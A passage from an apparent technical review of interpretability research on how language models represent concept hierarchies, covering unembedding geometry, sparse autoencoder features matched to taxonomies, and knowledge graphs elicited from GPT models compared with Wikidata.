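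Golechha and colleagues, whose work Lee and colleagues cite, raised a broader objection. They applied the method to made-up categories of unrelated objects and again found right angles and polytopes. They got similar results when they replaced Gemma's trained vectors with random ones. They also found that the vectors for joy and sadness were perpendicular, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

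The idea of the proof is easiest to see in a space with at least as many dimensions as there are words. Whitening can then make all the word vectors perpendicular to each other and equally long. Park and colleagues themselves give an example of a nonsense hierarchy, in which the child class is {dog, sandwich, running} and the parent class also contains France, scientist and diamond. Suppose each word vector has length one, and let the concept vectors be the averages c for the child and p for the parent. Then

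p·p = 6 × (1/6 × 1/6) = 1/6,
c·p = 3 × (1/3 × 1/6) = 1/6.

Since p·c equals p·p, p·(c − p) = 0, and the angle between p and c − p is exactly a right angle. This depends only on the child's words also being among the parent's words.

Gemma has far more words than dimensions, so its word vectors cannot all be perpendicular. The argument still holds approximately, because the cosine between two random directions in n dimensions is typically about 1/√n, which is 0.02 for Gemma. Random points also form polytopes just as easily. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and random points in a space of this size almost never do.

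Park and colleagues use a similar derivation to explain why their shuffled vectors gave right angles when they used all the words. Both sides therefore accept that nested sets of words are enough to produce the pattern. They disagree about whether the real vectors show anything more.

### What random vectors do not reproduce

The test with 70% samples suggests that they do. Suppose a parent class has twice as many words as its child, and we draw a separate 70% sample for each. Only about 70% of the child's sampled words will also be in the parent's sample. If the vectors are random, this reduces c·p to about 70% of p·p, and the cosine is −0.24, close to the −0.2 that Park and colleagues found. With real vectors, the cosine can stay near zero if the words in a class resemble each other, because the class vector then depends less on which words are sampled.

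A test on held-out words supports the same conclusion. Park and colleagues estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words and projected the remaining 30% onto it, on a scale where an ideal member scores 1 and a non-member scores 0. For most concepts, the held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. With shuffled vectors, the held-out words also scored close to 0. Sibling concepts such as "mammal" and "bird" had similar vectors in the real model but nearly perpendicular ones after shuffling.

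The words in a WordNet class have something in common in Gemma's unembedding vectors, and the objection from random concepts doesn't explain this. But the size of the effect is uncertain, because "dog" and "dogs" count as separate words. One may be used for estimation and the other held out, which makes the test easier. The test also doesn't require a taxonomy. The vectors for words about sailing, such as "sail", "harbour" and "captain", probably resemble each other too, though these words do not belong to one narrow class.

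Park and colleagues also calculated the effect of adding the difference between two concept vectors to the final hidden state. Moving from "plant" towards "animal" raised the scores of animal words relative to plant words by 5.1 on average. It changed the scores of reptile words relative to mammal words by only −0.06 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2. This average fits the theory well, but a shift of 1.2 multiplies the odds between two words by about 3.3, so the effect on individual pairs can be considerable.

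This intervention is a much less demanding test than the steering experiments on hidden states by Sakata and colleagues. It takes place at the last step of the computation, so no later layers have to respond, and the change in scores follows directly from the inner products. The words compared were also among those used to determine the concept vectors, so two random sets of words would show some of the same effect.

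### What whitening changes

The right angles also depend on whitening. When Park and colleagues centred Gemma's vectors but did not whiten them, the cosines were no longer close to zero.

Whitening shrinks the directions in which the vectors vary most and stretches those in which they hardly vary. Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, measured this effect in models that turn images and captions into vectors. The "hierarchy" in their title is the ranking of directions by how much the vectors vary along them, not a taxonomy. The leading directions accounted for 66–69% of the vectors' length before whitening and 9–27% after it. Much of the remaining length was in directions that the models treat as noise. The figures may not apply to unembedding vectors, but whitening works the same way on any set of vectors.

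Park and colleagues use whitening to approximate a way of measuring angles in which concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a word and the sex of the person it refers to, are perpendicular. This is a reasonable choice, but it means that the right angles result partly from how they measure angles. A pattern that appears both with and without whitening would be better evidence about the model.

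### Co-occurrence as an explanation

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, describe a pattern of this kind and offer an explanation for it. They start from how often two words appear near each other in text, using the measure

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½ (P_ij + P_i P_j)).

P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur together, and P_i P_j is what that probability would be if they occurred independently. M is therefore zero for words that occur together as often as expected by chance, and positive, up to a maximum of 2, for words that occur together more often.

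Nava and Wyart calculated M from English Wikipedia, counting words up to 16 positions apart and giving more weight to closer pairs. On average, M fell steadily with the number of is-a links between two words in a simplified version of the WordNet hierarchy. For words d links apart, the curve they fitted is

f(d) = 1.967 e^(−1.235 d).

This gives 1.967 for a word with itself, 0.572 for words one link apart, 0.166 for two links, 0.048 for three and 0.014 for four.

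The link to geometry comes from word2vec, an older model that gives each word a fixed vector. Earlier research had shown that training word2vec approximately finds the leading eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one for each word, that multiplication by M only scales by a constant, called the eigenvalue. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate of the word vectors, and those with larger eigenvalues account for more of the variation between words.

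Nava and Wyart proved what these eigenvectors look like when M depends only on distance in a regular tree and decreases as distance grows. In the leading eigenvector, all words have the same sign. The others include splits, in which words on one side of a branching point have positive numbers and words on the other side have negative ones. The leading split at a high branching point has an eigenvalue at least as large as that of the leading split at a lower one, so broad divisions come before fine ones.

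### A worked example with seven organisms

In their example tree, "organism" splits into "plant" and "animal", "plant" splits into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" splits into "bird" and "fish". We can use the fitted curve to check the order of the splits.

For the split at the top, give "organism" the number 0, "plant" 1, and "flower" and "tree" 0.867 each. The animal side gets the same numbers with a minus sign. Multiplying M by this list gives the following for "plant":

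f(0) − f(2) + 2 × 0.867 × f(1) − 2 × 0.867 × f(3)
= 1.967 − 0.166 + 0.992 − 0.084 = 2.71.

The terms come from "plant", "animal", the two kinds of plant and the two kinds of animal. For "flower", the same procedure gives 2.35, which is 2.71 times 0.867. For "organism", the plant and animal terms cancel, leaving zero. The procedure multiplies every number in the list by 2.71, so the list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2.71.

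For the split between siblings, "flower" gets 1, "tree" gets −1 and every other word gets 0. The result for "flower" is f(0) − f(2) = 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80. For each of the other five words, the contributions from "flower" and "tree" cancel because the word is equally far from both. By symmetry, the split between "bird" and "fish" also has eigenvalue 1.80.

The table lists all seven eigenvalues.

| Eigenvalue | Pattern |
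|---|---|
| 3.47 | All seven words have the same sign |
| 2.71 | Plants against animals |
| 1.80 | Flower against tree |
| 1.80 | Bird against fish |
| 1.73 | A difference between levels of the tree |
| 1.20 | "Plant", bird and fish against "animal", flower and tree |
| 1.06 | Another difference between levels |

The division between plants and animals has the larger eigenvalue because each side has three words, and related words on the same side reinforce each other. In the resulting vectors, "flower" and "tree" share their first two coordinates and differ in a later one, much like "mammal" and "bird" in the two-dimensional example. Yet the only input was a rule that words closer in the hierarchy occur together more often.

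The values 1.80 and 1.73 are so close that small irregularities in real text could mix their patterns. A program may also return a mixture of the two sibling splits, because patterns with equal eigenvalues can be combined freely. Nava and Wyart therefore compare groups of leading eigenvectors rather than matching them one by one.

### Tests on word2vec and Gemma

They sampled trees of 15 words from WordNet, in which every word above the bottom level had two children, with up to 5,000 trees for each possible top word. For each tree, they compared the k leading eigenvectors that the theory predicts with those of the actual word vectors. If the columns of V are the predicted eigenvectors and those of U the actual ones, the overlap is

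g(k) = ‖UᵀV‖² / k.

It equals 1 when the two groups span the same space and averages k/15 when one of them is random.

The researchers tested two sets of vectors, word2vec-style vectors calculated from the Wikipedia counts and Gemma's whitened unembedding vectors. Both overlapped with the prediction clearly more than the same vectors did when shuffled among all the words. In a stricter control, the researchers kept each tree's 15 vectors and shuffled only their positions within the tree, and the true arrangement still overlapped more. Only 21 words could serve as the top of a 15-word tree, but 144 could serve as the top of a seven-word tree, and most of these smaller trees beat the stricter control. Each concept had just one word form, so near-duplicates such as "dog" and "dogs" could not have increased the overlap.

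Unlike the right angles, the match also held for Gemma's vectors without whitening. The match was much weaker, though still above the controls, for hidden states from the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model. That may be partly because the researchers gave the models single words with no surrounding sentence and did not look for the best layer.

The word2vec result is partly a check on the theory's assumption, since the vectors and the fitted curve come from the same counts. The result for Gemma is more informative, because its vectors were not calculated from a table of co-occurrences. Lee and colleagues cite another finding that points towards co-occurrence. In two other models, Merullo and colleagues found linear representations for relations whose words often occur together, such as country and capital, but not for rarer combinations such as company and chief executive.

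Nava and Wyart then looked for the right angles in artificial word vectors, which they built from the fitted curve and the WordNet distances without using a language model. They applied the method of Park and colleagues with separate 70% samples, and the child-minus-parent differences were again nearly perpendicular to the parents. They mainly compared this result with random parents, the weak baseline, but shuffled vectors also gave values further from zero. The artificial vectors even separated held-out members of a class from other words, although the results were more scattered than Gemma's.

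So the results that random vectors could not explain do not require a special mechanism for hierarchy either, as long as words become less similar as the distance between them in the tree grows. The experiment with artificial vectors doesn't show that raw text produces the right angles, because the researchers built the WordNet distances into those vectors. The evidence that real text has roughly this structure comes from the Wikipedia counts and the word2vec test. The theory also leaves out words with several common meanings and does not explain how training a transformer produces such vectors.

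### Similarity is not class inclusion

Unlike the is-a relation, co-occurrence is symmetric. In the seven-word tree, M is 0.572 both for "plant" and "organism", the word above it, and for "plant" and "flower", a word below it, so the value does not show which word in a pair is more general. The entries of the leading eigenvector do hint at generality. They are 1.00 for "organism", 0.97 for "plant" and "animal", and 0.59 for the four words at the bottom. A model could use them to estimate how general a word is, but that estimate would not represent the fact that every flower is a plant.

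The theory also describes averages over many pairs of words, and individual pairs can depart from the curve. For example, vectors based on co-occurrence should place "dolphin" closer to "fish" than a taxonomy would, since a taxonomy classifies dolphins only as mammals. Animals like this would test class inclusion better than the average over hundreds of synsets, which a few misplaced words hardly change.

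In this framework, even a perfect vector for "animal" would only make an animal word more likely to come next, which is useful for completing "At the zoo we saw a". Finding such a vector would not show that the model draws conclusions from class membership.

Models may still use the geometry even though co-occurrence can produce it. Nava and Wyart say that such an organisation may be useful even though it did not arise because it was useful. The geometry of unembedding vectors cannot settle whether models use it, because these vectors are applied only after the rest of the computation. Park and colleagues state that their technique works only for the final layer, and Lee and colleagues warn against using such results to justify claims about earlier layers. The linear maps from child to parent, which work on hidden states in the middle layers, therefore need separate evidence.

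## Do the features found without labels correspond to taxonomy entries?

In the tests so far, the researchers chose the concepts, such as "mammal", in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its features without such a list, and researchers then check whether any of them corresponds to "mammal". If one does, the SAE can't have learned it from their labels. But the results depend heavily on assumptions built into the SAE, especially about how many features can be active at once.

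### Matching a feature to a class

Researchers compare a feature with a class by treating each as a set of examples. Precision is the share of the feature's active examples that belong to the class. Recall is the share of the class's examples on which the feature is active. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is high only when precision and recall are both high.

The simplest method picks the feature with the highest F1 for each class. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) describe several problems with this method in SAEs trained on images. An SAE may split one concept among several features, such as a separate feature for each breed of dog. They therefore match each class to a group of features, starting with the best one and adding others that cover the remaining examples until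 F1 stops rising. A larger SAE also has more features to choose from, so its best match scores higher by chance alone. To correct for this, they subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

A feature may match an annotation well only by coincidence. For instance, if birds with striped bellies tend to appear against the same background, a feature that responds to the background could match the "striped belly" annotation. Klotz and colleagues tested for this with pairs of images that differ in one attribute. Larger SAEs matched the annotations better, but their matched features tended to respond less reliably when only the attribute changed.

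Some features fit no single class but might fit a combination of properties. *Using Knowledge Graphs to Measure and Characterize the Interpretability of Deep Learning* (d'Aquin and Klochko, 2025) takes the 20 inputs that activate a unit most and the 20 that activate it least, and trains a small decision tree to separate them using facts from a knowledge graph. For a model that classifies painters' biographies, one tree scored 92.5%, relying mainly on whether DBpedia, a graph extracted from Wikipedia, linked the painter to socialist realism. That unit came from a clustering method, not an SAE. A poor fit could mean either a bad feature or an incomplete graph, as d'Aquin and Klochko point out. A good fit is also weak evidence here, because with 40 examples and many properties to choose from, some trees will fit by chance.

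### Features for the letters of the alphabet

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses concepts whose correct labels are indisputable, such as "tokens that start with b". These concepts also form an exact hierarchy, since every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s". The paper pairs each of 36 SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B with each letter of the alphabet, giving 936 pairs. For each pair, it takes the most selective feature among those active on at least 70% of the tokens that start with that letter.

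The feature roughly matched the letter in only 5% of the pairs. Most often, in 55% of pairs, the feature was active on almost all of the tokens that start with the letter (median recall 0.97), but the total number of tokens it was active on was 2.7 times the number that start with the letter. That implies a precision of about 0.97 / 2.7, or 0.36, so nearly two thirds of the tokens that activate such a feature start with some other letter. The share of matches was still 5% when the feature was chosen by best F1 instead.

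Recall is measured only on tokens in the class, so it can't show whether a feature is also active on other tokens. A feature active on all tokens would have a recall of 1. Precision can show this, but only if the test contains a realistic number of other tokens. For example, if 5,000 of the 100,000 tokens in a vocabulary start with "b", a feature active on all tokens would detect "b" tokens with a precision of 5% across the vocabulary, but 50% in a test with equal numbers of both kinds.

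| | Whole vocabulary | Balanced test |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that start with "b" | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Other tokens | 95,000 | 5,000 |
| Feature active on "b" tokens | 4,850 | 4,850 |
| Feature active on other tokens | 8,650 | 455 |
| Precision | 36% | 91% |

The feature is the same in both columns. Zhang and colleagues saw this effect with a description that a language model wrote for the "b" feature. The description scored 0.93 on a held-out sample, but its F1 on the whole vocabulary was 0.55.

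The extra tokens for the "b" feature included "getBean" and "listBox", and features for other letters likewise favoured tokens with the letter near the start. So the SAEs had learned something close to the human concept, but broader. Spelling is a special case, and features for "mammal" or "furniture" might match better or worse. But letters are a useful test because the mismatch can't be due to a debatable taxonomy.

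### What a hierarchy of features requires

A taxonomy also needs the right relations between features. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, set out seven requirements. People should be able to interpret each feature, a parent should be more general than its children, and children of the same parent should resemble each other. The other four concern what happens on a single input. The most important is that an active child implies an active parent, which they measure as

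P(parent active | child active) = (inputs with both active) / (inputs with the child active).

In a perfect hierarchy this equals 1. The parent should also usually be at least as strongly active as the child, its strength should rise with its children's, and an active parent should often come with an active child. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) builds the main rule into artificial test data by setting a child feature to zero whenever its parent is inactive.

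Absorption breaks this rule. For example, 200 of 1,000 tokens about animals might be about dogs, with the "dog" feature active on all 200. The "animal" feature might be active on 780 of the other 800 animal tokens but only 20 of the dog tokens, and never on anything else. It would then have 100% precision, 80% recall and an F1 of 0.89, which looks like a good match for "animal". But P(animal active | dog active) would be 20 / 200, or 0.1, so using the feature to find animals would miss 90% of the dog tokens.

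### Why sparsity works against a hierarchy

Absorption happens because training penalizes active features. If the direction of the "dog" feature already includes the animal direction, that feature alone can reconstruct the hidden state for a dog, and activating "animal" as well only increases the penalty.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, worked out what happens when several children occur together. Let v be the parent's direction, with length one, and let each child's direction be v + αr, where r is a direction of length one specific to that child and perpendicular to all the others. Each active feature costs λ. For k children, the SAE has two simple options:

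- k child features rebuild the hidden state exactly and cost λk.
- The parent feature alone costs λ + α²k, because it loses what is specific to each child.

The parent alone is cheaper when λ > α²k / (k − 1). With two children and α² = 0.5, this means λ > 1. With one child, the child feature is always cheaper. Activating the parent and all the children, as a taxonomy would require, costs λ(k + 1) and is never the cheapest choice. (*HiPACE* uses "absorption" for the loss of the children, the reverse of the usual meaning.)

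They then looked for this trade-off in SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, using WordNet families such as a parent term and its single-token children. They measured whether the SAE's features pointed more towards the family's shared direction or towards those of individual children. In families they had not used to develop the measure, the balance followed the order the theory predicts, with rank correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. Randomly regrouping the children did not reproduce this. Adding the family's direction to the hidden state made the parent category more likely, but adding a child's direction had the same median effect. This is evidence that related words share a region of the space, but not that the parent class has a separate feature.

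The results of the letter study depend heavily on sparsity. The table gives results for SAEs with about 65,000 features that keep only the few strongest features for each token. Here, a child feature is one that mainly covers some of a letter's tokens.

| Features active per token | P(parent active given child active) | Letter's tokens with only a child active | Precision of the parent feature |
|---|---|---|---|
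| 40 | 0.41 | 35% | 0.80 |
| 160 | 0.91 | 4% | 0.42 |
| 640 | 0.99 | 0% | 0.16 |

With 640 active features, the main rule for a hierarchy holds almost perfectly, but only because the parent feature is so broad. On average, it is active on at least half the tokens for each of nearly nine letters. The rule is therefore informative only when considered together with precision.

The model may still represent the general concept despite these failures. In the sparsest of these SAEs, which kept 20 features per token, the parent feature had a positive score on 85–96% of the tokens where only a child was active, but the SAE dropped it because other features scored higher. A probe on the same hidden state might find the parent class.

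### Hierarchies in images and text

Grandien and colleagues applied their requirements to six types of SAE, using only images encoded by CLIP, DINOv2 and the image-processing part of Gemma 4. Most SAEs do not produce an explicit hierarchy, so the researchers linked two features as parent and child if the parent was usually active whenever the child was. This rule largely guaranteed in advance that the features would meet the main requirement. Even so, the activation strengths of parents and children often did not match, and in a standard SAE an active parent seldom had an active child. The researchers call it "soft" absorption when a strongly active child weakens its parent.

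Most hierarchies had only two levels, except for that of an SAE trained to rebuild its input at several levels of sparsity. It placed chickens under birds, and roosters, hens and eggs under chickens. It also grouped angels with birds, and put swimming pools and billiard tables under one feature for "pool". These groups make some sense, but not all of them would be valid is-a links in an ontology, since an egg is not a kind of chicken.

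The design of the SAE can also guarantee the main requirement, that a child feature is active only when its parent is. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) attach a small SAE to each general feature and run it only when that feature is active. They took the idea from the geometry that Park and colleagues reported, and supplied no taxonomy. On hidden states from Gemma 2 2B, this design rebuilt the input better than a standard SAE. One general feature covered marriage, with features for engagement and divorce beneath it. These share a topic, but divorce is not a kind of marriage. In the image experiments, the child features were often more general than their parents or had no clear meaning, even though the design ensured that they were active only when their parents were.

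For text, the letter study did find some genuine is-a links among SAE features, though most of the apparent ones have to be discarded. For each feature, Zhang and colleagues looked for the most selective other feature that covered at least 70% of its tokens. When the covering feature was active on fewer than 1% of all tokens, 70% of the pairs passed a test for is-a links. For example, features for Reuters and CNN lay under one for news media. When the covering feature was active on more than 10% of tokens, only 3% of the pairs passed, and 87% of the nested features lay under some broad feature.

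Starting from the human hierarchy was much less successful. Across all the SAEs, there were 58,104 cases in which one spelling concept contains another, and the matching features kept that nesting in only 0.8% of them. In 39% of cases, both concepts matched the same feature. The features for "tw" ended up under "w" instead of "t" because the "w" feature also covers tokens whose second letter is "w".

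Comparing the directions of features cannot replace comparing their activity. *Tree SAE* (2026) derives why the direction that detects a child feature should be nearly perpendicular to the one that represents its parent, so comparing these directions does not distinguish correct parent-child pairs from incorrect ones.

Linking features that occur together gives a graph of shared topics rather than is-a relations, as it does with words. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, selected Gemma features characteristic of a biology textbook, using history and geology textbooks for contrast. They linked features that were active in the same sentences and added automatically written labels to the links. The graph reflected the book's chapters, but chapter information had also helped to select the features.

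### Training features to follow a taxonomy

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TaxoSAE*, give up the idea of working without labels. They stack one SAE for each level of a taxonomy and reserve a feature for every concept. The lowest SAE learns from labelled questions, such as "How many years does a cow typically live?" with the label "cow". Each higher SAE reads the reconstruction from the one below and gets its target from the taxonomy. If the lower SAE assigns probability pᵢ to concept i, the target at the next level is

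t = argmax over parents j of Σ pᵢ, summed over the children i of j.

For instance, if cow gets 0.5, bat 0.2 and eagle 0.3, then "mammal" gets 0.7 and "bird" gets 0.3, so the target is "mammal". The taxonomic part of the loss is −log qₜ, which is small when the right parent feature is active. Here qₜ is the probability that the higher SAE assigns to the target. Other parts of the loss reward accurate reconstruction, sparsity and correct answers to the questions.

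Tests of the method used a taxonomy of animals and one of biographical relations, such as "birth city" under "place of birth". The baselines in the table use features from SAEs trained without labels at levels above the lowest.

| Test | Baseline | TaxoSAE |
|---|---|---|
| Read the top-level class in questions about a middle-level relation | 60.7% | 92.0% |
| Change the answer by swapping middle-level relations | 16.3% | 41.8% |
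| Place untrained animals in the right middle-level class | 26.0% | 63.9% |

Suppressing a concept's feature also had a selective effect. The model then answered at most 2% of questions about that concept correctly, but still got 91–100% of the others right. However, both taxonomies had only 18 concepts at the bottom level, six in the middle and two or three at the top. On questions about the two top-level animal classes themselves, TaxoSAE identified the right class 50.6% of the time, no better than guessing between them.

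Most of this is poor evidence about what a language model learns from ordinary text, because Guo and colleagues first fine-tuned the model, GPT-2 small, on the facts and is-a links in each taxonomy, then trained the SAEs on the same taxonomy. When they removed the taxonomic loss, reading and control fell to the level of random features. This is unsurprising, since that loss ties the reserved features to their concepts.

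The animals left out of training are more informative. No training label identified beetles as insects, yet questions about beetles activated the insect feature, so the hidden states for beetles must resemble those for the insects used in training. Testing a probe on new concepts gives the same kind of evidence, and similar controls are needed here, such as retraining the SAEs with random classes. Repeating the test on a model without the fine-tuning would also help.

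### Matching entries between knowledge graphs

A class may have no feature of its own but still activate a recognisable combination of features. In *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde (2025) compared these combinations for classes from several ontologies about academic conferences. An existing answer key listed 174 pairs of equivalent classes, such as "Author" in two of the ontologies. The similarity between feature combinations correlated only weakly with this key, at 0.09 or 0.18 depending on how they phrased the class in English. Keeping only the features that were also active on a French or Chinese translation raised the correlation to between 0.20 and 0.39. The features that remained for "Author" had automatically generated descriptions about topics such as numerical outputs, so it is unclear whether they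 capture the meaning of the class.

One reason for weak results is that some features are active on almost everything. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, deal with this by giving rare features more weight. If feature f is active on n_f of the N entries, its weight is

log(N / (1 + n_f)), or zero if that is negative.

The method multiplies each activation by its weight and ranks the candidates in the other graph by cosine similarity. For the class "trainstation" in NELL, a graph that software built from web pages, the top match in DBpedia was correctly "RailwayStation". Two features for railways and stations accounted for 93% of the similarity. With ordinary hidden states, "RailwayStation" ranked fifth, and a class for car engines ranked first.

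The table shows results for Gemma 2 9B. Each score is the average of 1/rank for the correct entry, so a score of 1 means the correct entry always came first, and the score would be 0.5 if it always came second.

| Entries matched | Text similarity | Hidden states | SAE features, unweighted | SAE features, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NELL to DBpedia | 0.936 | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.976 |
| YAGO to Wikidata | 0.899 | 0.860 | 0.872 | 0.962 |
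| NCI Thesaurus to Disease Ontology | 0.779 | 0.701 | 0.696 | 0.817 |
| Mouse anatomy to human anatomy | 0.734 | 0.812 | 0.801 | 0.886 |

The weighting was essential, and so were the learned features, since random features with the same weighting did worse than plain hidden states on every task. The advantage was smaller for Llama 3.1 8B, where removing the main direction shared by all the hidden states worked as well or slightly better on three of these four tasks.

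The scores look high partly because the tasks are easy. Every entry had a counterpart among the candidates, and about half of the correct biomedical pairs had identical names. Text similarity alone scored above 0.7 on all four tasks. The method also matches equivalent entries, not parents with children, so it could match "trainstation" with "RailwayStation" even if no feature for "building" was active on either.

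## How does the knowledge a model states compare with curated graphs?

The most direct way to compare a model with a curated graph is to ask the model questions, but questions drawn from the graph can't reveal anything the model has learned that the graph leaves out. To avoid this limitation, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, had the model write out what it has learned as a graph, called GPTKB, which they could then compare with resources such as Wikidata.

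### From answers to a graph

The researchers began with one seed entity, the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and asked the model for facts about him as triples of subject, relation and object, such as "Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT". At least one triple had to give the subject's class. The model then separated the objects that name entities from other values, such as dates, and the researchers asked it about each new entity in the same way. This process reached MIT in one step, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three.

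The model words each answer afresh, so the raw graph contains many names for the same relation, such as "instanceOf" and "isA". An algorithm goes through the names from the most to the least frequent and compares each with the more frequent ones. It merges a name into the most similar of these if their similarity exceeds

1.4 × log(frequency of the name) / log(frequency of the commonest name),

with a minimum of 0.75 and a maximum of 0.95. If the commonest relation occurs 3.1 million times, for example, a relation that occurs 10,000 times needs a similarity above 0.86, while one that occurs 1,000 times needs only 0.75. The algorithm merges classes in the same way. It can also merge names that should stay apart, such as "founder" and "founder of", which point in opposite directions.

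To build a taxonomy, the algorithm first prompts the model for general categories. It then inserts the classes one by one, prompting the model at each level for the category the class belongs to. In the first GPTKB, built from the small model GPT-4o-mini, a second language model judged 64% of the links between classes and their parents to be correct.

### A hundred million statements from GPT-4.1

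In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the process with GPT-4.1, a much stronger OpenAI model. The run took 18 days, cost about $14,000 and produced 100 million triples about 6.1 million entities. In a sample, 43% of the subjects were in Wikidata. The researchers also checked 1,000 random triples automatically against web search results and found 75.5% true, 5.0% plausible and 19.5% false. They checked 100 triples by hand and found 75% correct and 14% incorrect.

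Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, examined how this graph is organised. Its largest class is "person", with 1.06 million members, which the merging step failed to combine with a separate class, "human", with 139,000. Together they make up 19% of all entities. Films and companies follow, with about 2% each. In Wikidata, 38% of the entries are scholarly articles, 10% are humans and 7% are astronomical objects. This difference reflects the many standardised bibliographic records in Wikidata at least as much as it reflects the model.

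The relations differ too. After "instanceOf", the most frequent are "locatedIn", "occupation", "country" and "notableWork", and "notableFor" is also in the top ten. Ghosh and colleagues point out that relations about achievements are much more prominent than in Wikidata. These relations resemble the opening of an encyclopedia article, which says what a person is known for. "notableFor" would be hard to define precisely in an ontology, because its object could be a book, a battle or a personality trait.

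### Categories with almost nothing in them

The model proposed a taxonomy with science, technology, engineering and mathematics as top-level categories alongside the humanities and the arts. Ghosh and colleagues then looked at where a random sample of 1,000 entities fell in it.

| Top-level category | Share of entities |
|---|---|
| Humanities | 60.0% |
| Arts | 23.8% |
| Business | 7.0% |
| Technology | 4.0% |
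| Engineering | 1.3% |
| Science | 0.2% |
| Mathematics | 0.0% |

They conclude that the model has a "twofold" worldview, in which the way it organises knowledge is disconnected from the knowledge it has. This conclusion is stronger than the numbers support. The process queries the model further only about named entities, such as Marie Curie and Warsaw, and not about general concepts such as "prime number" or "photosynthesis", which make up much of mathematics and science. Also, entities are sorted by class, so a mathematician whose class is "person" counts towards whichever category contains persons. Still, the result shows that a model's outline of a subject is a poor guide to what a graph built from its answers will contain.

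### Marriages recorded on one side

The spouse relation is symmetric. One axiom in an ontology is enough to express this, and software can then add every missing reverse link. In GPTKB v1.5, only 16% of spouse triples and 23% of sibling triples also appear in reverse.

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether the links were missing only because the process had not prompted for them. They took 100 spouse triples without a counterpart and asked GPT-4.1 for the reverse. It gave the right name in 9% of cases, no name in 13% and a wrong one in the rest. They conclude that the model cannot judge whether a relation is symmetric, but the test measures recall. The model may recall an obscure spouse from a famous person's name but not the famous person from the spouse's name. It might still get the reverse right if the prompt contained the original statement. The test is good evidence that the model does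 not store a marriage as one fact that it can look up from either side.

Other triples would violate ontology axioms. The objects of "children" are sometimes people and sometimes numbers, so a range axiom requiring persons would reject many of them. In more than 4,000 family triples, a fictional character has a real relative or a real person has a fictional one. For example, the character Alexander Hamilton in the musical *Hamilton* has the historical Eliza Hamilton as his wife.

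Some of the errors come from how the graph was built. Ghosh and colleagues collected 50 triples that they could not verify by hand. In 32, the object was wrong but was usually a related entity. In nine, the subject was obscure, ambiguous or non-existent. In the other nine, the relation made little sense, probably because the algorithm had merged the wrong names. The 19.5% of triples judged false may therefore overstate how often the model itself was wrong.

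### Munich the city and Munich the film

GPTKB v1.5 identifies an entity by its name, so it treats the city of Munich and the 2005 film *Munich* as one entity, and "New York City" and "The Big Apple" as two. In August 2026, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski published GPTKB 2.0, which corrects this by giving every entity an identifier and a short description as well as a name (*Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*).

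Suppose the model names "Munich" as a notable work of the actor Mathieu Amalric. The software finds the five existing entities with the most similar names and shows them to a model along with the triple. Because the existing Munich is a city, the model classifies this one as new and writes a description of the film. A second check compares that description with those of other entities of the same name. This is needed for names such as "Faculty of Law", which belongs to 309 separate entities in the finished graph. Later questions about the film include its description, so the answers are not about the city.

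The new graph, GPTKB 2.0, has 38.4 million triples and combines 2.3 million names into 1.6 million entities. Without disambiguation, the same data would give the Eurozone 365 members. GPTKB 2.0 lists 30, while the true number is 21. The remaining excess is partly because the graph treats countries and their governments as separate entities.

The share of triples judged true rose from 75.5% to 92.8%, but the new graph also uses a newer model, GPT-5.1, and a different checking procedure. In *GPTKB 2.0*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) repeated the check without showing the judge each subject's description, an experiment that helps to interpret the increase.

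| Judgement | v1.5 | 2.0, judge sees no description | 2.0, judge sees description |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 75.5% | 80.0% | 92.8% |
| Plausible | 5.0% | 10.3% | 5.5% |
| Implausible or false | 19.5% | 9.7% | 1.7% |

Without descriptions, the share judged true is only 4.5 points higher than in v1.5. A true statement about the film *Munich* can look false to a judge who thinks it is about the city. Many of the apparent errors in earlier graphs may therefore have been statements whose subject was unclear. The same problem arises in any comparison with a curated graph, because one must first decide which entry the model's word refers to.

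### What absence from Wikidata means

Web checks indicate that most of the GPTKB v1.5 subjects not found in Wikidata are real. The checks confirmed that 85.3% of all subjects exist, while only 43% were found in Wikidata. At least 42% of all subjects were therefore confirmed but not found in Wikidata, which is about three quarters of those not found there. Some of these may be in Wikidata under another name.

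In GPTKB 2.0, where names are less of a problem, 36.8% of sampled entities were not in Wikidata. Hu and colleagues could verify 90.5% of these on the web and found no evidence for 4.6%. An entity's absence from Wikidata is therefore only weak evidence that it doesn't exist, as the open-world reading suggests. Likewise, a fact missing from GPTKB may still be encoded in the model if no prompt elicited it.

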